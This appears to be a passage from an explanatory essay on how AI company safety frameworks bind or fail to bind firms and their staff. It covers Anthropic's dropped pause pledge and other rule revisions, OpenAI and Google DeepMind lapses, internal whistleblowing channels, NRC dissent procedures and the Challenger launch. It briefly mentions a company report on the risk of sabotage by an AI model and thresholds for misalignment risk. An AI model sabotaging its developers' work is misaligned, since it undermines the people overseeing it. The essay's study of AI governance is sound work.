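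Large organisations also divide work so no one feels responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it is hard to say that any of them is responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and what they intended or knew, since blaming only the person at the top, or everyone equally, doesn't solve the problem.

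Braham and van Hees separate two versions of the problem. In one, nobody can be held responsible for what a group did. In the other, some people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. For example, one engineer might know that a model's safety test was too easy, and another that its filter often fails. Each might think the flaw she knows about is small because the other protection will work. Unless they talk, neither will see that the model has no effective protection.

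Thompson judges an individual by what an average official could have achieved in the same position, according to a review of *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A junior tester probably can't stop a release, but she can report that a test was invalid. She would be responsible for not reporting it, even if ten colleagues also noticed and said nothing.

### Asking for a review

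An employee can reduce both dangers by asking for a review, because this gets the problem noticed without letting one person settle it. Suppose again that 20 people each have a 10% chance of wrongly seeing a problem. The chance that at least one of them asks for an unnecessary review is still 88%. If that wastes 10 points of work, the expected loss is about 9 points. If they could instead publish a secret, which would do 500 points of harm and could not be undone, the expected loss would be about 440 points.

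Employees should need much less confidence to ask for a review than to do something irreversible. Reversible acts can still do damage before anyone notices, or waste effort if people keep undoing each other's work. But several people with the same worry can share one review, while each additional person who knows a secret makes it more likely to get out.

The curse also applies when one person can block something good. If 20 reviewers could each veto a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block about 88% of safe models. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a training run when they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes is less dangerous than a permanent veto, because the group can correct a mistaken pause.

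### Combining conflicting estimates

A review has to produce a decision even when colleagues disagree widely, and they may. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a model will contribute to a disaster and another gives 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, multiplies them and takes the square root. This geometric mean gives odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of about 1%. A company that delays releases when the risk is above 3% would delay this one under the first method but not the second.

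*Average probabilities, not log odds*, another forum post, defends the arithmetic mean. This mean makes sense if one expert has all the useful information and nobody knows which one. It also keeps probabilities consistent. If exactly one of three things must happen, and each expert's probabilities for them add up to 100%, the averages will too, while probabilities derived from the geometric means of the odds may not.

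Very low estimates affect the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If the second expert lowered hers from 0.1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.3%. This is sensible if she has excellent evidence but dangerous if she is overconfident. A single estimate of zero would reduce the combined risk to zero. A reply to the post points out that averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives the same answer as the geometric mean, has worked better on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But forecasters there can learn from thousands of results, while experts on AI catastrophes have no such record.

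The right combined estimate can fall outside the range of the individual estimates. Suppose two experts both start with a 50% estimate of a danger, find separate evidence against it and each lower their estimate to 25%. Someone who combined their evidence should put the chance at 10%, because each expert found something the other didn't know. If both had read the same report instead, the answer would still be 25%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the right adjustment to an average depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related proof that, except in trivial cases, no weighted average of probabilities can match the conclusion of someone who treats the experts' opinions as evidence and updates on them correctly.

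Philosophers disagree about how much a person should change her mind when a peer, meaning an equally capable colleague, disagrees. David Christensen gave the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. If both are usually equally accurate, neither should remain confident that the other is wrong. Philosophers who generalise from such cases think peers should move towards each other's opinions, and some think they should give both opinions equal weight.

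Thomas Kelly objected that the advice to compromise ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend did the sum correctly, she has better support for her answer than the friend who made a mistake. But both will probably feel they did it correctly. Critics also point out that the advice may defeat itself, because many capable philosophers reject it and its supporters would have to move towards their view.

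The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started with the same assumptions. Bostrom and colleagues mention doubts about applying this to real disputes, where people often start with very different assumptions. Two researchers could read every test of a model and still disagree because one had always expected advanced AI to be dangerous. They may also disagree about whether they are peers, since each might think the other's starting assumptions show poor judgement.

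Compromise can also destroy useful information. If every employee moves towards her colleagues' estimates before telling the company her own, the company may receive 20 similar numbers and mistake them for independent agreement. An employee should therefore write down her estimate and her reasons before the discussion, even if she changes her mind afterwards.

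## When the company itself changes or breaks its rule

An employee who defers to her company's safety framework relies on the company to follow it too, and companies don't always do so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment, the pledge to pause. Some people who had believed in the pledge called this a broken promise, while the employee who led the rewrite of the framework thought the pledge had been a mistake from the start.

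### Why companies make promises they later want to escape

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how a good plan can stop being attractive once people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan time-inconsistent. The government does what seems best at every step and ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

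Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company promises to pause if it ever builds a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The promise immediately brings the company 10 points of benefit because cautious researchers agree to join. There is a 20% chance that the company will have to pause. If it does, it will lose 30 points but prevent harm that it values at 20, for a net loss of 10. Making the promise and keeping it is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 8 points on average. But if the dangerous model arrives, the company already has its researchers and can avoid the 10-point loss by breaking its word. Researchers who foresee this won't join, so the promise will bring the company no benefit.

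The company would do better if it couldn't break its rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, another economist, explained why giving up an option can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take it seriously. Schelling also observed that companies benefit from other people's right to sue them, because few people would lend money to a borrower they couldn't sue. Nobody outside Anthropic had that kind of power over its pause pledge, and its board could amend the policy, so only the fear of losing people's trust held Anthropic to the pledge. In the example, the company would keep its rule only if it valued that trust at more than 10 points.

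A company may also want to get out of its promise because the promise was a bad one. If a pause would really lose 80 points, the promise was worth 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −2 points, from the beginning. A company that has discovered this and a company that is giving in to temptation will both argue that pausing would do more harm than good. To tell them apart, outsiders have to ask whether the company has learned something it couldn't reasonably have known when it made the promise.

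### How the pause pledge weakened

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

Anthropic widened this escape clause in October 2024 so that an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could trigger it, where the original had required something close to a malicious actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including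 the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Williams and Freund explain that the February 2026 revision reversed Anthropic's starting point for future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing safeguards. It offered information in place of the old pledge, mainly through the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

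### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to invent these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. A month later he began to press for a different kind of policy. He believed the existing rule was harmful, but he spent a year getting it changed instead of breaking it. He gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he spoke for himself, not the company.

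Karnofsky's main complaint was that Anthropic had set itself some impossible targets. He thought making models hard to jailbreak was ambitious but achievable, and he credits the old policy with getting many busy departments to work on it. But most people took the policy to also require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers once a model could dramatically speed up AI research or substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach either point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. He compared the problem to a 5-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record.

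Karnofsky also felt pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down alone. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 left much room for such pressure, since the company followed up only on answers that implied more risk.

A reader called aysja replied that if the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgement, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. Taking away the pause removes the temptation to understate the danger, but it also leaves the company free to release a model it knows is dangerous. Karnofsky answered that people feel pressure in every organisation and that this doesn't prove a failure of governance. He is probably right that Anthropic will write franker reports when less depends on them, but those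 reports will also do less to stop a dangerous release.

Finally, Karnofsky thought that a company pausing alone would achieve little, because the evidence of danger would be too weak to persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in those circumstances would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might be right one day, but he doubts that anyone can define the circumstances well enough to promise one in advance. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 shows that a leading company can stop some of its work and remain competitive, but that pause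 lasted two weeks, and Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last years.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. When METR first proposed such clauses in 2023, it wanted any company that used one to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky had come to expect that nobody would react to such an announcement, and that other companies would just learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

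These arguments make a good case that the old policy was flawed, but Anthropic could have foreseen some of the flaws. Karnofsky admits that he already thought state-proof security was out of reach if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the target anyway, partly because he expected companies to push back on anything unrealistic. He didn't expect people to treat the policy as a hard commitment that was very difficult to revise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he repeatedly warned people that the security target was unachievable. He says Anthropic employees dismissed the warning, and many people told him to defer to Jason Clinton, a senior member of the company's security team.

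### What Anthropic owed to people who believed the pledge

Anthropic pointed out that it had always planned to treat the policy as a "living document". But its employees had often described the commitments as firm. Habryka recalls that they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

In one written exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. After Anthropic revised the policy, Hubinger said he had only been describing what was in it at the time. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, amends its privacy policy a week later and then shares them.

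*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy. Thomas conceded that the original text and many employees had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

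People who never worked for Anthropic may also have relied on the pledge. Habryka describes talking to people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Karnofsky accepted that such accounts were probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. Nobody has shown how many people took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge.

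The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) can help clarify what the company owed them. He argues that a person who carelessly leads others to rely on a plan must take reasonable steps to protect them from loss if the plan changes. A timely warning may be enough. A promise creates a stronger duty, because the person must keep it unless the other person agrees otherwise or there is a special justification for breaking it.

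Suppose a researcher turned down another job in the autumn of 2025 because she believed Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. According to Thomas, staff had been able to read early discussion of something like the new policy since January. Even under Scanlon's weaker duty, whoever recruited her should have told her the company might drop the pledge. Telling her would have been a very small burden on Anthropic. The claim that the company owed her a pause whatever the consequences is much harder to defend, and few of its critics made it. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, and Mowshowitz was glad it had admitted the change in advance. Both still thought it should face some penalty for breaking its word.

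Williams and Freund compared three courses open to Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and honour it, at the risk of falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something in return, which they thought was the best option.

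Anthropic also had options between these. It could have dropped the impossible security target but kept a promise to pause for a few months, or until the board voted to continue. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain level. They also concede that a pause would have sent a credible warning, which a published report is unlikely to do. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that without a fixed line that stops development, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

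The decision was still hurting Anthropic's reputation in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the loss of the pause pledge. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done instead.

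Dario Amodei's essay about pausing new releases appeared twelve days later, though it wasn't necessarily a response to the statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed giving the government power to block risky training, which partly addresses a complaint Williams and Freund had made in the spring. They had argued that a company that says it can't act safely alone should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

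### Lapses and quieter changes at Anthropic

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four shortfalls. It had completed some evaluations late and used weak testing methods. It had also replaced its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. In one field, it hadn't designed its tests to leave the promised margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

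The company deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but in three of the four cases it responded partly by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about new tests and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It argued, plausibly, that a rushed schedule led to worse tests. But a company that relaxes each rule it breaks will comply more often even if its behaviour doesn't improve.

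Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before it developed models at the level below, and Hubinger had cited this promise as evidence that the policy could force a pause. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the promise in March 2025 on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter protections of the third level, ASL-3.

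On 14 May 2025, eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded every "sophisticated insider", meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that such a theft wouldn't add much to the risks the standard was meant to address.

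The timing of the change suggests that Anthropic might otherwise have failed to meet its own standard. Karnofsky recalls that some staff thought the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. But others had always understood the standard less strictly, and Anthropic may have had temporary measures that would have met the old wording. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have failed.

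Six months later, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was not meeting even the narrower standard. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate spies, but it kept copies in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights from the machines there. Clinton replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He and Karnofsky also pointed to the May revision, which they read as excluding the people Habryka had in mind.

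Habryka had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted the number was that high but promised to push for clearer wording. The practical danger may have been small, since Habryka put the chance of such an attempt within a year at about 6%. But the person in charge of revising the policy and one of its closest readers couldn't agree on whom it covered, so an ordinary employee had little hope of proving a breach.

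Anthropic may also have broken its new policy within weeks of adopting it. Version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion of how certain new models changed its assessment of the risks, immediately for a public release and within 30 days for some models that only its staff used. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* (2026) argues that the company probably missed the deadline for Claude Mythos. It gave a few outside customers early access but published its discussion only on 7 April, when it announced the model. Whether this was a breach depends largely on whether early access counts as a public release. Anthropic revised its rules for these discussions in May.

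### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, when a demanding rule was about to apply to it too. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High risk in biology. It put the High safeguards in place for that release and didn't use the clause.

OpenAI faced a harder test with Astra in August 2026. It could have rewritten its rule for Critical models before applying it, but it paused part of its training instead. A security incident contributed to the decision, but the pause is still better evidence that a framework can restrain a company than any written promise.

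OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team that month. If so, it applied its strictest rule and broke up the team named after the framework at about the same time. A company can weaken a framework this way without changing its text, so employees should keep track of who has the time and authority to carry it out.

At Google DeepMind, the best-known dispute is about a late safety report. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, and Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring them. As with Mythos, the two sides disagreed about what counts as a release. If a company can decide this for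 itself, it can choose when its duty to report begins, even if the public is already using the model.

### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Companies need to revise their frameworks because AI changes quickly and early rules contain mistakes. An employee can judge a revision by its timing, the reasons the company gave, who approved it and whether the old rule was about to put the company at a disadvantage. The table applies most of these tests to four of the revisions.

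| Revision | How soon the old rule might apply | Main reason | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals, April 2025 | Three months before its first High-risk system in biology | Rivals might not adopt comparable safeguards | Published in the new framework |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before its first ASL-3 model | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Recorded in a public changelog |
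| Anthropic drops the pause pledge, February 2026 | Possibly within two years | Some targets were impossible to meet alone | Staff saw drafts for at least three months; the public saw the policy on the day it took effect |
| Anthropic amends its automated-research threshold, July 2026 | One month before it reported that it had not crossed the threshold | The old wording left one case unclear | Recorded in a public changelog |

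A company that changes a rule just before it applies isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because people often discover a rule's faults when they first try to use it. But the company is also most tempted to weaken the rule at that point, so it should have to give better reasons for the change. The May 2025 revision does worst by this standard. Anthropic made it only days before the rule would have applied, and the new wording was very loose. Karnofsky later couldn't find out why the company had chosen it.

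The February 2026 revision does better, because Anthropic announced it openly and Karnofsky answered objections at length. But one of the old rules was closer to applying than the two-year estimate suggests. It required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, the company admitted how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and only two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. Its voluntary report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 served some of the same purpose as the required case.

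Later conduct can also show whether a company meant what it said. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the new research threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress had slowed so much that overall progress was no faster than before. The change looked convenient in August, when the company reported that it had not crossed the threshold. But in November it treated the threshold as met, so the change had not made the threshold impossible to meet.

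The approval process for changes is the weakest safeguard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the two people whose decisions the policy most constrains, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no chance to object first. Two months' notice, except in emergencies, would let employees and outsiders challenge a change while the old rule still applied.

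An employee who decides that the company revised a rule to evade it usually can't report the revision as noncompliance, because the company followed its procedure for changing the rule. Her complaint is that the company misled people, and to support it she needs a record of what executives and recruiters said about the old rule while they were asking others to rely on it.

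## Raising a concern or refusing a task inside the company

Most safety concerns at an AI company probably start as a question to a colleague and go no further. An engineer who asks why a test is missing from a report may learn that another team ran it last week. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she needs a more formal route, and which routes are open to her depends on her employer and on what she thinks has gone wrong.

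### Anthropic

Anthropic has a formal procedure for complaints that it isn't following its own safety framework. It published the procedure in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns. Employees and board members can use the procedure, and it seems that research partners such as outside testers can too. Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at that point.

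An employee can give her name or report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting platform. Anonymity may not protect her much if only three people saw the test result she is complaining about. She doesn't need proof to report, because the procedure covers suspected breaches.

An employee's complaint goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases and interprets the policy. The officer may therefore have to investigate his own decision. In the 2025 procedure, complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. By July 2026, Anthropic had promised staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. That member doesn't have to be independent of management. This could matter because the officer and the chief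 executive approve Risk Reports together, so a complaint about a Risk Report is often a complaint about both.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record its findings. The board gets a quarterly update that includes the reports Anthropic rejected. Anthropic tells the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and may also tell the public. A wrongly rejected report should therefore still reach the board, but perhaps three months late and probably as described by management. The framework sets no deadline for an investigation and gives the reporter no right to a reasoned answer or an appeal.

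Anthropic also promises in the framework to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, but the promise doesn't mention people who refuse to do a task. An employee who wants to refuse work because she reasonably believes it would breach the framework should check the separate noncompliance policy. She should also report the suspected breach in writing before she refuses, so that nobody later treats her refusal as ordinary insubordination.

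AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. When AIWI wrote, Anthropic had informally given METR some information about how often staff used the system but had not committed to publishing such figures regularly. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether staff make few reports because little goes wrong or because few of them trust the system.

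### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers much more than breaches of the company's safety framework, and it applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. OpenAI divides complaints into misconduct and AI safety concerns and handles the two very differently.

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on AI safety. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then assigns an investigator without a conflict of interest, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. Unless something unusual happens, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days.

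At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm its customers or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can also go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance then asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

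Breaking a safety commitment can be either misconduct or a safety concern. Suppose a team releases a model before finishing a test that the *Preparedness Framework* requires. This is misconduct if the team knew about the requirement, but probably only a safety concern if the team misread it, since OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who notices that the test wasn't finished usually can't tell whether the team knew, so she should report the facts under both headings and ask for a formal investigation.

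OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. A reporter who turns out to be wrong is still protected, unless she knew her claim was false. OpenAI also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. This clearly covers a tester who refuses to falsify a result. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who refuses to work on a release she thinks is too dangerous if the release follows every rule, because OpenAI doesn't treat a disagreement about risk as misconduct.

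"Honest feedback or performance management" doesn't count as retaliation under the policy. Any employer would want that exception, but a manager could use it to punish a complaint with a poor review and defend the review as honest feedback.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges OpenAI's policy to be the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has made public. OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. However, AIWI found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no published figures on how staff use the system.

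### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by November 2025 and gave no reason, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI noted that there was still no published policy in late January 2026. Employees can raise concerns through the channels in Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation. In April 2026 the company added a governance section to its safety framework, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, calls the section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

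An outsider therefore can't say who at Google DeepMind would investigate a claim that the company had skipped a required test, or how long that would take. The private procedures may be good. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google's managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, so staff have some reason to want the details in advance.

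### Which complaints have somewhere to go

| Complaint | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke its framework | Noncompliance report | Misconduct report if the breach was intentional, otherwise an AI safety concern | Google's general channels |
| The framework allows too much risk | Comment on a Risk Report, or a safety suggestion | AI safety concern | No specific public procedure |
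| The framework is too strict | Comment on a Risk Report, or a suggestion | Ordinary discussion | No specific public procedure |
| The framework ignores a danger | Comment on a Risk Report, or a safety suggestion | AI safety concern, if OpenAI's own technology is the source | No specific public procedure |

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company's safety framework is too lax can't use the noncompliance procedure if the company is following that framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and she can also comment on a draft Risk Report. Anthropic shares the full final reports with at least 200 employees and lightly edited versions with everyone who has regular clearance, so she may be able to criticise evidence that outsiders never see. However, the people who receive her comments don't have to reply.

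An employee can also argue that the public version of a report leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. If the model is past the automated-research threshold and she persuades any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic must commission an outside review.

On paper, OpenAI gives employees a better way to raise the same complaint. Its examples of safety concerns include insufficient safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from more capable models, none of which has to involve a broken rule. But Compliance mainly checks who made the decision and what they knew. If an employee objects that the right people had the right information and still judged badly, Compliance can conclude that the process worked and close the matter.

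None of the three companies has a public procedure for an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. She can say so in a meeting or a comment, but no investigator could find in her favour.

Using an internal channel can also be risky. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That share is high partly because most people report internally first, including 75% of those behind successful cases in 2021. But if both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. Part of the reason is that an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

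### Dissent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff formally object to a decision even if the agency broke no rule in making it. It has separate procedures for drafts and settled positions.

The non-concurrence process applies to draft documents, which reviewers sign to show their agreement before the NRC issues them. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, gives the example of an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed it, and any of them could have recorded a non-concurrence instead of an approval. The form, which includes the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page*, has space for the employee's objection, the supervisor's view and the agency's written answer. A manager senior to the person who signs the document then settles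 the matter.

Staff can report an objection to the final decision-makers along with the document it concerns. When NRC staff proposed changes to the inspection programme, for instance, they told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view from a non-concurrence.

An NRC employee who objects to an established position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), a panel of people who know the subject reviews the objection, and the objector has a say in who sits on it. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must give the objector a decision and the reasons for it. The objector can then appeal to the agency's executive director or to the commissioners. Contractors can file opinions too, and the NRC may pay for the time they spend on them.

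An emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The plant's licence allowed its reactor to run for ten days with only one working generator, and the owner asked for permission to run it for up to 62. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the request, and its staff filed opinions against the decision (Lochbaum, 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). Staff can also complain that the agency is too strict. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an employee who objected on the grounds that no regulation covered the issues that inspectors had cited as violations at the Cooper plant in Nebraska.

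Staff seldom use the procedure. They filed 28 opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency had decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014). It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. But the survey did not include objectors who had left the agency, some perhaps because of how it treated them.

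Other surveys suggest that staff who objected were treated worse afterwards. In 2014, about three quarters of respondents to a survey of staff who had objected said they later received poor performance reviews, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). About 63% felt left out of work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. The inspector general's office confirmed several of the claims about poor reviews. Utility Dive reported that in a small 2016 survey of people who had filed Differing Professional Opinions, every respondent felt excluded and passed over for promotion.

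Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, was struck by how much the NRC resembled the plants it regulated. After workers found serious damage to a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, the NRC kept the reactor shut until spring 2004, partly because it wanted a better safety culture there. In a survey of the plant's workers, 67% believed that management wanted to hear about problems. In the NRC's own 2012 survey, only 61% thought staff could tell the truth to their superiors without fear of reprisal.

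The NRC's experience suggests that a good procedure can get an objection onto the record and force an answer, but can't stop colleagues from resenting the objector. It is harder to say how often the procedure improves safety. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) points out that the number of cases can rise because staff trust the system more or because the agency is making worse decisions. Senior managers told him they would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal answer.

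The procedures were also slow. A non-concurrence typically took 59 business days, and the goal for a Differing Professional Opinion was 135, which the agency sometimes missed. In March 2026 the NRC cut the targets to 11–15 and 11–21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks each objection by its importance to safety and frees the assigned staff from their other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, but two cases are too few to show whether the reviews are still thorough. The ranking could also go wrong when the objector and the agency disagree about how important the problem is.

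### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' sections, and after several flights engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a vice-president in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a small team to work on the seals, but the team struggled to get resources.

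On 27 January 1986, the next morning's launch of *Challenger* was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA officials attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

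Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the most senior NASA officials who approved the launch never knew about Thiokol's original advice.

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were right, but they argued their case badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched at about 24°C, which made temperature seem unimportant. The commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. It found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above and on all four at 17°C or below. If the engineers had shown NASA those numbers, NASA would have found it much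 harder to dismiss their fear as a hunch.
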